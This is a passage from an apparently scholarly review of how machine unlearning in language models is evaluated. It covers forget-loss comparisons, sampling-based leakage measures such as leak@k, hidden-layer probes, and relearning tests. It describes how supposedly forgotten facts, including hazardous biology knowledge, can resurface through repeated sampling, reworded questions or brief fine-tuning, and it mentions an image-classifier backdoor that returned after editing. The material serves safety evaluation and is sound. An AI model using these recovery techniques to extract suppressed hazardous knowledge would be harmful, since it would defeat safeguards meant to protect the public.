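The Wikipedia experiment also shows that a reference can be ambiguous. Shilov and colleagues compared their model with one trained without biology articles and another trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. Their model had a higher loss on biology than either, which they count as stronger removal. They say of the Spanish experiment that a model trained on perfectly filtered data should set the ceiling, but they had no such model for biology. Articles on other subjects contain some biology, so the filtered models had learned some too. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes the general difficulty that unwanted text often appears inside harmless documents, so removing whole documents also discards good data. The comparison can't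 show whether the extra loss reflects better removal or overshooting.

Shilov and colleagues describe the loss as a proxy that may not reflect performance on real tasks. Their models were too small to give meaningful results on tests of dangerous knowledge such as WMDP.

### Fixed answers and generated answers

Cho and colleagues argue that even a comparison with a retrained model can mislead if it uses a fixed list of answers. They used gradient ascent to make the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 forget 1% of TOFU. Forget quality, scored on paraphrased answers and reported as the logarithm of the p-value, improved from −20.73 to −5.03. Yet the model still reproduced recorded answers word for word, including one that said an author's father was a florist and his mother was a game developer. When they scored the recorded answers instead of the paraphrases, forget quality was −31.05.

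The score of −5.03 is a failing one, although the paper presents it as a sign of apparent success. On the base-10 scale the paper says it uses, −5.03 is a p-value of about 0.00001, and the usual threshold of 0.05 corresponds to −1.3. That scale is doubtful, because with 40 questions per model the p-value can't fall below about 10⁻²³, which rules out a score of −31.05 for a single pair of models. If the scores are natural logarithms, −5.03 is a p-value of 0.007, which also fails. The paraphrases partly hid the problem, but comparing the unlearned model's ordinary forget loss with the retrained model's would have caught it. On the recorded answers, the unlearned model's loss was close to zero and the retrained model's was much higher.

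Their broader objection is stronger: a fact can appear in more wordings than any list can hold. They propose a measure called FADE, which uses the models' own answers:

FADE = average of log(p_retrained ÷ p_unlearned) over answers from the retrained model
+ average of log(p_unlearned ÷ p_retrained) over answers from the unlearned model.

Cho and colleagues sample 100 answers per question from the unlearned model and from a retrained one, then compute how probable each answer is under both. Their score has two terms. The first grows when the unlearned model gives too little probability to answers that the retrained model would give, and the second grows when it gives answers that the retrained model wouldn't. Identical models score zero. Since retrained models differ from one another, Cho and colleagues also compare several trained with different seeds to find a realistic minimum score.

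None of the five unlearning methods they tested on TOFU came near that minimum. Gradient ascent moved the model further from the retrained one as training went on, and negative preference optimization often leveled off well short of it. Their example question, about the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father, shows why. The table gives the loss in nats on three whole answers that a retrained model might guess:

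| Answer | Three retrained models | Negative preference optimization | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professional videographer | 1.2, 2.8, 6.4 | 25.1 | 1,856 |
| A respected dermatologist in Taipei | 1.9, 0.9, 1.7 | 29.9 | 2,112 |
| An accountant | 4.1, 4.2, 6.8 | 25.2 | 1,608 |

The retrained models were not trained on the answer, but they favor similar plausible guesses. Both unlearned models give almost no probability to any of the guesses, even those unrelated to the forgotten fact. The retrained models also differ by several nats on some answers, so the target for any one answer is a range.

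FADE avoids the narrow focus on recorded text, but it still uses a logarithm, which exaggerates changes among tiny probabilities. Neither unlearned model would ever call the father an accountant, yet the loss on that answer is 64 times as large after gradient ascent as after negative preference optimization. A more serious problem is that FADE can understate a leak. Suppose an unlearned model reveals a secret in 1% of its answers, and a retrained model would produce it once in a million. The leak adds only 0.01 × log(10,000), or about 0.09 nats, to FADE. A polite refusal can add far more, since one refusal from a model trained with direct preference optimization had a loss of 72 nats under the retrained model. FADE is therefore a reasonable measure of resemblance to a retrained model, but it could badly mislead a developer who mainly wants to keep a secret.

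### Which text to score

The choice of text matters even when the facts are the same. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained small GPT-2 models on 10,000 invented biographies and on questions about half of the people. The models learned to answer questions about the other half too. The researchers then made the models unlearn one attribute at a time, such as a person's employer, using only question-and-answer pairs.

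Gradient ascent reduced accuracy on the targeted questions to below 20%, but a model given the start of a biography often still filled in the employer. It retained about 20 percentage points more accuracy on biographies that had appeared ten times as often in training. The gap between answering questions and completing biographies widened as the models grew from 20 million to 210 million parameters. Training a model to answer "I don't know" left its accuracy on biography completion at 98% or higher.

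They found a similar split in OLMo-7B, whose training data are public. After unlearning frequently mentioned facts, the model often still answered paraphrased questions about them. Where its answers did get worse, it kept more than 99% of its earlier probability on the right choice when asked whether a stated answer was true or false. This test measures the probability of the word "True" or "False", not the forget loss, but it shows that a model can stop producing an answer and still recognize it.

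The synthetic experiment also shows that the retrained-model standard can mislead if taken literally. The models had learned the facts from biographies, and the question-and-answer pairs in the forget set were never in the original training data. Retraining without the forget set would therefore reproduce the original model, with all its knowledge intact. A more useful reference would be a model trained without the biographies, with losses compared on both the biographies and the questions. A developer who compares losses only on the text used for unlearning may be using the wrong text, even if the method is right.

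### Models that nobody can retrain

Retraining is practical in TOFU because the model learns about the fictional authors only during fine-tuning, so Maini and colleagues had to repeat just that stage. For a fact learned in pretraining, a developer would have to find every document that states or implies it, then repeat the pretraining without those documents. Krishnan and colleagues could count how often a country and its capital appear close together in OLMo's training data, but they had no version of the model trained without those passages.

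An earlier checkpoint can sometimes stand in for a model retrained without the data. On TOFU's forget sets, the truth-ratio test couldn't distinguish the retrained models from a base model that had never been fine-tuned on TOFU. So a company that added private records during fine-tuning and kept the earlier model has a usable reference for relative likelihoods. The absolute loss is less comparable, because the base model also hasn't learned the style of the recorded answers. No such checkpoint exists for a fact that a large model learned from thousands of pretraining documents, so the developer can only guess what the forget loss should be.

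## The case for judging by many sampled answers

A developer without a retrained model to compare losses against can read the unlearned model's answers instead. Most unlearning benchmarks check one greedy answer per question. But deployed systems usually sample, so they can give answers that greedy decoding never would. Some researchers therefore reject both the forget loss and the single greedy answer as measures of behavior.

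A greedy test can mislead because the greedy answer can change completely while the recorded answer keeps much of its probability. The opposite error occurred in the OPT-1.3B experiment, where the loss soared but the harmful replies continued. *ShadowBench* (2026) reports a milder case of this, in which gradient ascent on Qwen3-8B raised perplexity on the forget set from 2.53 to 127.67 but lowered word overlap with the recorded answers only from 0.311 to 0.272.

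### Putting a limit on the leak rate

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, turned this concern into a statistical test. They ask a model the same question n times, score each sampled answer for leakage, and calculate a limit that the true leak rate is unlikely to exceed. In the simplest version, an answer either leaks or doesn't. If S of the n answers leak, the upper bound is the leak rate at which

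probability of S or fewer leaks in n answers = α,

where α is the accepted risk that the bound is wrong. Scholten and colleagues normally use 1,024 answers and an α of 0.01. With no leaks at all, the equation becomes (1 − p)^1,024 = 0.01, which gives a bound of 0.45%. A clean result therefore never proves that the leak rate is zero.

When answers can leak partially, the bound is the share of sampled answers that score above a chosen threshold, plus a safety margin of √(ln(1/α) / 2n). This bound holds for any distribution of scores, but it is much looser, with a margin of 4.7 percentage points for 1,024 answers at α = 0.01.

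They tried the simple version on a Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. An answer counted as a leak if it contained the keyword for its question. Under greedy decoding, the unlearning appeared to have succeeded. With sampling, the upper bound on the expected leakage was above 10% for 38% of the questions. A bound that high requires about 80 leaks among the 1,024 answers sampled for a question.

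This result does not support Scholten and colleagues' further claim that simple sampling retrieves most or all of the forgotten information. The 38% is a share of questions, and a model could pass the 10% mark on a question while answering it wrongly nine times out of ten. They also did not test a model that had never read the books, so the figure includes any keywords such a model would have guessed.

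### When the average matches the greedy score

Their results on TOFU give less reason to sample many answers. A developer who cared only about average leakage would have learned almost as much from one greedy answer per question. They trained Phi-1.5 to forget 10% of the fictional authors and scored its answers with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the recorded answer. After gradient ascent, the score was 0.32 with greedy decoding and averaged 0.31 over sampled answers. The corresponding scores were 0.33 and 0.32 for gradient ascent with a retain loss, and 0.22 and 0.21 for negative preference optimization (NPO). For RMU, a method that pushes the model's internal representations of forgotten text in a random direction, sampling gave a lower score than greedy decoding, 0.60 against 0.70.

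Scholten and colleagues reply that the average doesn't show how much more some sampled answers overlap with the recorded answer than others. For use during development, they propose a score equal to the mean plus twice the standard deviation. This score was 0.41 for gradient ascent. But answers that differ in word overlap don't necessarily differ in how much they leak. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a fictional author who writes historical fiction. An answer that names fantasy instead has a ROUGE-L score of 0.8, because nearly all the other words match.

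Reisizadeh and colleagues have a better explanation of why the averages agree. They scored answers by entailment, using a separate language model to decide whether each answer implied the recorded one. After NPO on TOFU, 19% of the questions leaked under greedy decoding, and 20.5% of sampled answers leaked. Sampling leaked less often on the questions that had leaked under greedy decoding (62.4% of samples, down from all) and more often on the rest (10.7%, up from none), and these changes nearly cancel in the average. About two-fifths of all the leaking samples came from questions that had not leaked under greedy decoding.

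### Making the model more consistent

The remedy that Scholten and colleagues propose is to reduce the variety of answers to forget-set questions. They add two terms to an existing unlearning loss such as NPO:

total loss = unlearning loss + λ₁ × entropy on the forget set + λ₂ × entropy on the retain set.

The weight λ₁ is positive, so training concentrates probability on fewer tokens when the model answers forget-set questions. *BLADE* does the opposite and raises entropy on forgotten text. The weight λ₂ is slightly negative, to preserve variety elsewhere. During generation, if the most likely tokens in an answer have an average probability above 0.9, the temperature drops to zero, which makes decoding greedy.

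On TOFU, adding the entropy term to NPO reduced the standard deviation of the overlap score from 0.06 to 0.00, while the mean stayed at about 0.20. Utility showed no consistent decline. The weakness is that low entropy makes a model's answers consistent without removing its knowledge. If the recorded answer is still the most likely one when the entropy term starts to have an effect, the term will make it even more likely, so the other part of the loss must displace that answer first.

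When Reisizadeh and colleagues added the entropy term to NPO on a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the model leaked slightly more than with NPO alone. But they used a different model and a tenth of the original learning rate, and their description of the method doesn't include the temperature rule, so their test wasn't a close replication.

### The worst of k answers

Reisizadeh and colleagues object that Scholten's framework still considers one answer at a time, whereas a persistent user can ask repeatedly. Their measure, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing answer among k:

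leak@k = expected value of max(S₁, …, S_k),

where S₁ to S_k are the leakage scores of k independently sampled answers. If each answer simply leaks or doesn't, with probability p, this becomes

leak@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose 1% of a model's sampled answers to a question leak the forgotten information. The chance that at least one of 64 independent answers leaks it, called leak@64, is 1 − 0.99^64, or about 47%. With 128 answers, the chance is about 72%. The same model's leak rate under greedy decoding could still be 0%.

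The obvious way to estimate leak@k is to sample k answers and keep the highest score. That is correct on average but very noisy, because for a single question the result is either 0 or 1. Reisizadeh and colleagues instead sample n = 200 answers and average the highest score over every possible choice of k of them. If c of the n answers leak, the estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the share of choices that contain no leaking answer. With k = 64, one leak in 200 gives an estimate of 32%, and two leaks give 54%. Putting the observed rate of 2 in 200 into the simpler formula would give 47%. That shortcut comes out too low on average, because overestimating p raises the result less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. For graded scores, they apply the estimator at every threshold between 0 and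 1 and average the results.

The estimate is stable over a whole benchmark. In 25 repetitions on TOFU with different random seeds, its standard deviation was 0.001 at k = 1 and 0.007 at k = 128.

### How one early token releases the rest

A model can still give a forgotten answer in full if it samples an unlikely first token, because the rest of the answer may be likely once that token is in place. In the earlier example of a 20-token answer, only the first token had become improbable, and the whole answer had a probability of about 0.8%. Greedy decoding never produces that answer, but there is a 41% chance that at least one of 64 samples contains it.

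In this example, the summed forget loss is more informative than the greedy test because it gives the exact probability of sampling the recorded answer word for word from the model's unmodified distribution. Sampling measures very small probabilities poorly, but it also finds paraphrases and partial answers.

There is little direct evidence for the early-token effect. Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled 500 answers to each question about a set of news articles and examined those that leaked. One question was about the price of a practical driving test in Northern Ireland, which was £45.50. The probability of the next recorded token averaged 0.18 just after the pound sign, then rose to 0.64 and later to 0.86. These averages come from only two leaking answers. Many prices end in 50, so a model that had never seen the article might give the last digits an equally high probability. The mechanism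 follows from how generation works, but this example doesn't show how much of the leakage it causes.

### What 128 answers revealed

Reisizadeh and colleagues applied leak@k to three benchmarks. On TOFU, they put all 400 questions about 20 forgotten authors to a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. On the news part of MUSE, they put 100 questions about BBC articles to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. On the biology part of WMDP, they tested Zephyr-7B. The unlearning methods included gradient ascent with a retain loss, NPO and several of its variants, and RMU. The table shows TOFU results as percentages, scored by entailment. The sampled answers used a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 1.0. BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO that sets priorities between forgetting and retaining instead of adding the two losses.

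| Model | Greedy | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 64 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.3 | 28.8 | 63.5 | 84.4 | 88.6 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 29.5 | 26.1 | 57.0 | 78.6 | 83.5 |
| NPO with entropy term | 25.2 | 24.6 | 51.4 | 71.2 | 76.4 |
| NPO | 19.0 | 20.6 | 47.6 | 69.2 | 74.5 |
| BLUR-NPO | 9.5 | 10.9 | 30.7 | 49.6 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 8.3 | 16.9 | 38.0 | 56.5 | 62.2 |

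If every question leaked at NPO's average rate of 20.6%, eight answers would include a leak 84% of the time. The measured figure is 47.6%, so some questions must leak often and others rarely or never. Reisizadeh and colleagues summarize how leak@k grows with the number of sampled answers, k, by fitting 1 − leak@k = (1 − leak@1) × k^(−γ), where a larger γ means that further samples reveal more. The fitted γ is 0.36 for the original model, 0.22 for NPO and 0.16 for the retrained model.

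Leakage depends heavily on the decoding settings. On TOFU, it hardly rose with k when top-p was 0.2, even at a temperature of 1.0. When top-p was 1.0, it rose even at a temperature of 0.2. The first result follows almost directly from how top-p works, because a setting of 0.2 discards everything but the most likely token whenever that token has a probability above 0.2. A temperature of 0.2 raises the ratio between two probabilities to the fifth power. A token half as likely as the top one becomes 1/32 as likely, which is still enough to appear several times in 128 tries. A company that hosts a model could therefore suppress many leaks with a low top-p, though anyone with a copy of the weights can choose a different setting.

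On the MUSE benchmark, Reisizadeh and colleagues measured how much of a short recorded answer appeared in a model's reply. The model unlearned with NPO scored 0.23 with one reply and 0.94 with the best of 128, almost the same as the original model's 0.97.

The WMDP results show that leak@k, like the harmful rate, can give a good score to a model that writes gibberish. NPO's accuracy stayed at 26% for every k, about what guessing among four options would give. When the researchers added an "I don't know" option, the model chose it 94% of the time. In free text it wrote gibberish, and its leakage score was zero. Reisizadeh and colleagues call this over-forgetting, but judged by leak@k alone it would look like a perfect result. Multiple-choice questions also suit leak@k badly because a model that picked one of four options at random each time would have a 90% chance of being right at least once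 in eight tries.

### Training on the leaks

Reisizadeh and colleagues trace the leaks to the fixed forget set, which suppresses only the wordings it contains. Their training method, RULE, expands the forget set with the model's own leaks. After ordinary unlearning, it repeats three steps:

1. Sample several answers to each question, using the current model.
2. Score the answers automatically, and add those that leak to the forget set. Add good answers to retain-set questions to the retain set.
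3. Run the unlearning method again on the enlarged sets.

On TOFU, each round of RULE sampled 20 answers to each forget-set question and 5 to each retain-set question, then trained for five passes through the data. The three rounds took about two hours, compared with ten minutes for the initial unlearning. Li and colleagues also added sampled answers to the forget set, but RULE adds only those that a scorer identifies as leaks. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies a related idea outside unlearning by searching for a model's rare bad outputs and training against them.

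Applied on top of gradient ascent with a retain loss, RULE cut leak@128 on TOFU from 83.5% to 4.1%. The share of correct answers about retained authors was 39.7%, slightly above the original model's 36.9%. The improvement is large, but the conditions favored RULE. It trained on the same 400 questions used in the test, and the same kind of entailment score was used to select the leaks and grade the result.

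On MUSE, where the researchers wrote separate training questions, RULE with NPO reached 0.68 at k = 128. That is lower than BLUR-NPO's 0.79, the best of the other methods in that comparison, but far from zero. RULE scored 0.20 on retained news, compared with 0.32 for the original model. The two runs used different losses and different starting models, so the test questions may not explain the whole difference. Still, the MUSE result is the better guide to how RULE would do on questions that nobody anticipated.

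The retrained model scores 62.2%. Whether 4.1% is too low by comparison depends on the aim. A model that avoids even lucky guesses about 20 particular people keeps their details out of its answers, but also makes those people conspicuous.

### How much a worst-of-k score should count

The main difficulty with reading leak@k as a measure of memory is that the retrained model scores 62.2% on TOFU without ever having trained on the facts. That score is for its best of 128 answers. The original model did train on the facts, but its single greedy answer scores only 34.3%. A model can be right by guessing, and any model with a leak rate above zero approaches 100% as k grows. Given 64 or 128 attempts at the MUSE examples, the retrained model also names the right new bus route and the right number of gigabytes that hackers stole.

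Subtracting the score of the retrained model, which never saw the forgotten data, removes much of the effect of lucky guesses and brings the greedy and sampled results closer together. Under greedy decoding, the original model leaks 26.0 points more than the retrained one and NPO leaks 10.7 points more, so NPO has removed 59% of the excess. At k = 128, it has removed 53%. Gradient ascent with a retain loss removes 18% under greedy decoding and 19% at k = 128. The methods look much worse under sampling only in the raw scores. However, the correction needs a retrained model, which is also what limits the use of the loss, and it can't show whether the answer to any one question was remembered or guessed.

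A worst-of-k score also assumes that someone can recognize the worst answer. Reisizadeh and colleagues identify it by comparing each reply with the recorded text, which an attacker doesn't have. An attacker who collects 128 different guesses at an author's birthplace has learned little if the right one appears once. The danger is greater if the attacker can check each guess, as with a password, or if the right answer appears more often than the others. A reader can recognize insults or dangerous instructions without a record, and each bad reply does harm by itself. If 10,000 people each ask once and 1% of answers are harmful, about 100 people get a harmful answer, and the average leak rate describes that harm better than the worst of 64 answers does.

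Errors by automatic judges also matter more as k grows. If a judge wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless answers, a model that never leaks will have a leak@128 of 47%. TOFU shows a possible sign of such errors, since the retrained model's random samples are marked correct twice as often as its greedy answers (16.9% against 8.3%). A model's preferred guess would normally be right at least as often as its random ones, so the entailment model may be giving credit for loose wording. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compares three ways of detecting leakage (keywords, similarity of meaning and GPT-4o as a judge) and finds correlations above 0.99 between them. This is reassuring about overall levels of leakage, but judges could still make rare mistakes, and one wrongly flagged answer among 200 raises a question's leak@128 from 0% to 64%.

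Sampling many answers helps less in choosing between methods than its supporters suggest. Reisizadeh and colleagues report that rankings at different values of k, temperature and top-p mostly agree with greedy rankings. In the TOFU table, the five models before the retrained one keep the same order from the greedy column to k = 128. But the rankings can differ. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) reports a later TOFU comparison in which RMU had an ordinary entailment score of 17.4%, better than NPO's 18.6%. At k = 64, RMU leaked on 96.7% of questions, more than any other method and more than the original model's 84.3%. A developer who used greedy answers to choose between RMU and NPO would have picked the one that leaked more under repeated sampling.

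### Sampling the questions as well

Leak@k samples many answers but keeps the wording of each question fixed. Scholten and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their framework, whose guarantees apply only to the prompts tested. Cheng, Huang and Wang (2025), in *A Fully Probabilistic Perspective on Large Language Model Unlearning*, therefore sample questions too. They used NPO to make Llama 2 forget some of the fictitious authors in TOFU, then asked for the full name of one born in Kuwait City on a certain date. The model gave a wrong name. When they asked for the "complete name of the imaginary author" instead, it gave the right one.

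In their procedure, one language model rewrites each question in several ways, and the unlearned model then answers every version several times. They keep a rewording only if the unlearned model gives its answers to it at least as high an average probability as its answers to the original question. They chose this filter because confidence and leakage tend to rise together, with correlations mostly between 0.6 and 0.8 across the forgotten questions. The filter deliberately makes the test stricter, so the results describe questions that are likely to expose a leak rather than the mix that ordinary users would ask.

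## The case that outputs cannot prove forgetting

Sampling more answers to more questions gives a fuller picture of what a model writes, but it still examines only the model's outputs. The forget loss has the same limit because it is calculated from the output probabilities. Two models can match on both measures but differ in their hidden layers, which turn the prompt into lists of numbers before the network computes any probabilities. Some researchers therefore argue that a claim of forgetting needs evidence from inside the network.

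### Two networks with identical outputs

Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, prove that no score computed from outputs can certify that a network has lost what it knew. Their proof builds a counterexample. A network's last hidden layer produces numbers called features, and the output layer multiplies them by weights and adds up the results to get the logits. Let h_old be the original model's features. Take any other model, perhaps one retrained without the forget set, with features h_new, weights V and constants b. The counterexample computes both sets of features but gives the old ones a weight of zero:

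logits = V × h_new + 0 × h_old + b.

The middle term is always zero, so this padded network gives the same outputs as the retrained model on every input. Its forget loss and sampled answers are therefore the same, and a membership inference attack that queries the model does equally well on both. But the padded network still computes all the old features. A linear probe, a simple predictor trained on a network's features, can recover anything from them that it could recover from the original model's last hidden layer.

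A little training can reconnect those features, which the retrained model doesn't have. Suppose one of them has the value 4 and its weight for the recorded token is zero. The gradient of the loss with respect to that weight is (p − 1) × 4, or about −4 when the token is improbable. One step of ordinary training at a learning rate of 0.1 raises the weight to 0.4, which adds 1.6 to the token's logit.

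The proof shows that such a network can exist, not that gradient ascent or any other unlearning method produces one. It also assumes that someone can add features to the network. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that outputs can be enough to prove forgetting when features can't be added. For example, if a model is linear and its features are known, its outputs on enough different inputs determine all its weights. The result applies only to proving that a model has forgotten, since a model that still writes the answer it was meant to forget has not forgotten it.

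*Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) gives a version of the argument for classifiers that needs no extra features. When a classifier has more features than labels, some changes to the features leave every logit unchanged. A network with 512 features and ten labels has at least 502 independent directions for such changes, so its features can mark the forgotten images without affecting its outputs. This version is harder to apply to the last layer of a language model, which usually has far fewer features than there are tokens in the vocabulary, but information could still survive in earlier layers.

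The way a model was computed can sometimes prove that it has forgotten data, even if its outputs can't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built image classifiers whose output weights depend on the training data only through stored sums. Subtracting a person's images from those sums and rechecking a few choices gives the same model as retraining. In all 2,400 deletion requests they tried, the two models matched up to rounding error. But when they designed all the features by hand so that the guarantee covered every weight, the classifier labeled only 49% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. They did not test language models.

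### A language model that copies ignorance

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) built a close equivalent of the padded network with real language models. They trained one model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities on text in both languages, until the difference was close to zero. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had forgotten Korean almost perfectly.

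Lee and colleagues next ran a relearning test, which measures how quickly a model recovers forgotten material after brief retraining on part of it. The bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model. The researchers also trained a network with random starting weights to copy the same outputs, and it relearned at about the same speed as the English-only model. The two copies had the same target and differed only in their starting weights, so the faster relearning must come from something the bilingual model's weights had kept. An arithmetic experiment, in which the models had to forget multiplication and division, gave the same pattern.

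This experiment is the best evidence that the gap between outputs and weights arises in trained language models as well as in proofs. However, the models were very small, and the copying wasn't exact, so faint differences in the outputs may have remained. The experiment also suggests a remedy, which is to unlearn first and then train a fresh network to copy the unlearned model. In a variant that took less computation, the researchers partly scrambled the unlearned model's weights instead of starting with a fresh network. At the strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on filtered data, and producing it took 60–80% of the computation that retraining did.

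### What probes find in the hidden layers

Yong and colleagues looked for the forgotten information directly. They made ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, forget the airplane class in CIFAR-10, and trained ten models without that class for comparison. To test what the hidden layers still contained, they froze each network and trained a linear probe on its last hidden layer with all the original labels, including "airplane". They also measured how closely each network's airplane features matched those of the comparison models, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then retrained each network on five airplane images and counted the passes it needed to recognize 90% of unseen airplanes.

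| Model | Accuracy on airplanes | Probe accuracy on airplanes | Similarity to retrained models | Passes to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.2% | 0.58 | – |
| Retrained | 0% | 45.1% | 0.80 | 44–48 (7 of 10 models) |
| SCRUB | 0% | 46.0% | 0.52 | 4–5 (3 of 3 runs) |
| SSD | 0% | 70.2% | 0.60 | 25–35 (3 of 3 runs) |
| POUR-D | 0.02% | 70.2% | 0.63 | 15–16 (2 of 3 runs) |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 74.7% | 0.09 | never (3 runs) |
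| POUR-P | 0% | 83.4% | 0.63 | – |

The five unlearning methods in the table look as good as retraining when judged by accuracy alone, but the probe identifies far more airplanes in four of the unlearned networks than in the retrained one. A probe score of zero would be the wrong target, because even the retrained network, which never trained on airplanes, scores 45.1%. The features it learned from other classes help a probe pick out airplanes.

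However, the internal measures disagree with one another. SCRUB matched the retrained model under the probe, but its features were less similar to the retrained models' than the original network's were. It also relearned fastest, though by then its accuracy on the other nine classes had dropped to zero. The probe could easily detect airplanes in the Amnesiac model, but the model didn't relearn them within the time allowed. So a probe can detect information about a forgotten class even when brief retraining doesn't restore the model's ability to recognize that class.

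Bhattacharjee and colleagues report a clearer case, in which the trace did come back. They gave ResNet-18 a backdoor by stamping a small patch on 1% of its training images and relabeling them, so that the network assigned the attacker's label to almost any image with the patch. Editing one layer cut the attack's success rate from about 95% to 1.5%. When the edited layer was the last hidden layer, one more training step that included a few stamped images raised the rate to 97%. A network that had never had the backdoor stayed at 1–2% after the same step, so the step itself can't have taught the backdoor.

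For larger language models, the internal evidence is less direct. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) measured how sensitive the loss on a text is to each weight, and how much unlearning changes that sensitivity. They compared the change on hazardous text with the change on related harmless text, and made the same comparison for accuracy on questions. Across twelve methods applied to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the two comparisons were essentially uncorrelated (−0.13). For example, direct preference optimization changed sensitivity by 7.6% on the hazardous text and 17.8% on the harmless text, but reduced accuracy more on the hazardous questions. They caution that a change in sensitivity doesn't show that knowledge is gone, because it may also reflect suppression or rerouting.

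Their figures also give a recent example of how poorly the loss can track answers. Direct preference optimization multiplied perplexity on the hazardous text by about 10³¹, raising the average loss by about 71 nats per token, but accuracy on the hazardous questions fell by only 9% of its original value. RMU multiplied perplexity by about 10⁴, raising the loss by about 9 nats per token, and accuracy fell by 48%. The loss and the accuracy were measured on different texts, but a developer who ranked the two methods by loss would have put them in the wrong order for this test.

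### The margin cliff

Yin and colleagues connected relearning to the answer margin, which is the recorded token's score minus the highest score of any other token. They applied fourteen unlearning methods to Llama 3 models with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, using 10% of the fictional authors in TOFU as the forget set. In 41 of the 42 combinations, the average margin ended above the retrained model's, a pattern they call the "margin cliff". The exception was gradient ascent with a retain loss on the largest model, where the margin fell below the retrained model's only because the unlearned model had collapsed.

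They then fine-tuned each unlearned model on a few forgotten questions and measured how much its answers to the other forgotten questions overlapped with the recorded ones. Models whose margins had remained further above the retrained model's generally recovered more of the recorded answers. The rank correlation was 0.91, 0.89 and 0.78 from the smallest model size to the largest, and the ordinary correlation was 0.69, 0.65 and 0.45. The margin therefore ranks the methods well by how much they recover, but predicts the amount less precisely.

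Some of this link is unsurprising, because a method that barely changes a model leaves it with both a high margin and good recall. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) avoids this problem by saving a model at every stage of unlearning and comparing methods only when they have forgotten equally much. But weak unlearning doesn't explain every case in the margin study. One method, PDU, had an average recall score of 0.02 before the relearning test, and its answers had a word overlap of 0.43 afterwards.

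The margin is itself an output score. The padded network shows that outputs can't prove that a model has forgotten, but this study shows that an output score can still predict which models produced by ordinary unlearning methods will recover most.

### Why saturating losses stall, and what it costs to go further

Yin and colleagues explain the cliff by the balance mentioned earlier, in which the push from a saturating loss, such as negative preference optimization, fades until the retain loss offsets it. The retain loss affects forgotten answers because the forget and retain sets share wording. In TOFU, about 44% of the adjacent word pairs in the forget set's questions and answers also occur in the retain set. Training can therefore settle at a margin well above the retrained model's.

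The formal proof covers less than this explanation because it assumes that the retain loss keeps the recorded token's average log-odds above some floor. A token's margin is never lower than its log-odds, so if the floor is above the retrained model's margin, the unlearned model's margin must be too. The measured log-odds were high enough to confirm this directly in 34 of the 42 cases. Saturation explains the floor for only ten of the fourteen methods. The other four, which include RMU and gradient ascent with a retain loss, keep pushing on tokens that are already improbable. Their margins still nearly always ended above the retrained model's, so saturation can't be the whole cause.

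Their remedy, Margin Calibration, adds a short round of training with a penalty based on the margin m and the retrained model's margin m_ref for the same token:

penalty = (1/5) × log(1 + e^(5(m − m_ref))).

The strength of the push depends on how far the model's margin is above or below the target, not on the token's probability. It is 0.99 when the margin is 1 nat above the target, 0.5 at the target and 0.007 at 1 nat below. A second term limits how much the model's answers to unrelated instructions change.

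On the smallest model, this reduced the average word overlap after the relearning test from 0.41 to 0.18, and all fourteen methods improved. But average utility on TOFU fell from 0.27 to 0.11 when Yin and colleagues measured both with the same evaluation program. The main results show a larger fall, from 0.44 to 0.11, but those two figures come from different programs. Much of the damage to the two larger models was specific to TOFU, since their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed within 0.03 of their earlier values for eleven of the fourteen methods.

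The remedy also overshot its target, leaving margins on the smallest model about 31 nats below the retrained model's on average. Only two of the fourteen models passed TOFU's forget-quality test. Some of the apparent resistance to relearning may be due to the models having collapsed. After Margin Calibration, the RMU model had a utility of zero and a word overlap of 0.03 in the relearning test. Ataee and Triantafillou found the same ambiguity in their relearning tests, where badly damaged models recovered at most about one percentage point of accuracy, while RMU's model, which still worked on general text, recovered 27 points.

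### When the test supplies the answer

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, object that a relearning test may teach a model the information it is supposed to detect. They trained Phi-1.5, which came out before TOFU existed and so can't have seen its fictional authors, on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about some of them. The model then also did significantly better on held-out questions. It had no knowledge of these authors to recover, so it must have learned patterns that the questions share. An unlearned model could improve in the same way.

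They raise a similar concern about prompts that an algorithm optimizes to draw out forgotten knowledge. A prompt of 100 tokens from a 32,000-token vocabulary can hold about 1,500 bits. Correct answers to 55% of roughly 1,300 four-way questions amount to about 1,430 bits, so the prompt could in principle contain them all. But that is only a limit on capacity. The researchers they criticize optimized the prompt on fewer than ten questions, which can't have supplied the answers to all the others.

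The format of the test also affects the score. Feng and colleagues used one such prompt to test an unlearned model on questions about hazardous biology. The model scored 53.9% when they took the answer letter it rated most probable, but 26.3% when they checked the text it wrote. They recommend limiting how much information a test can add and testing models in the formats people will use.

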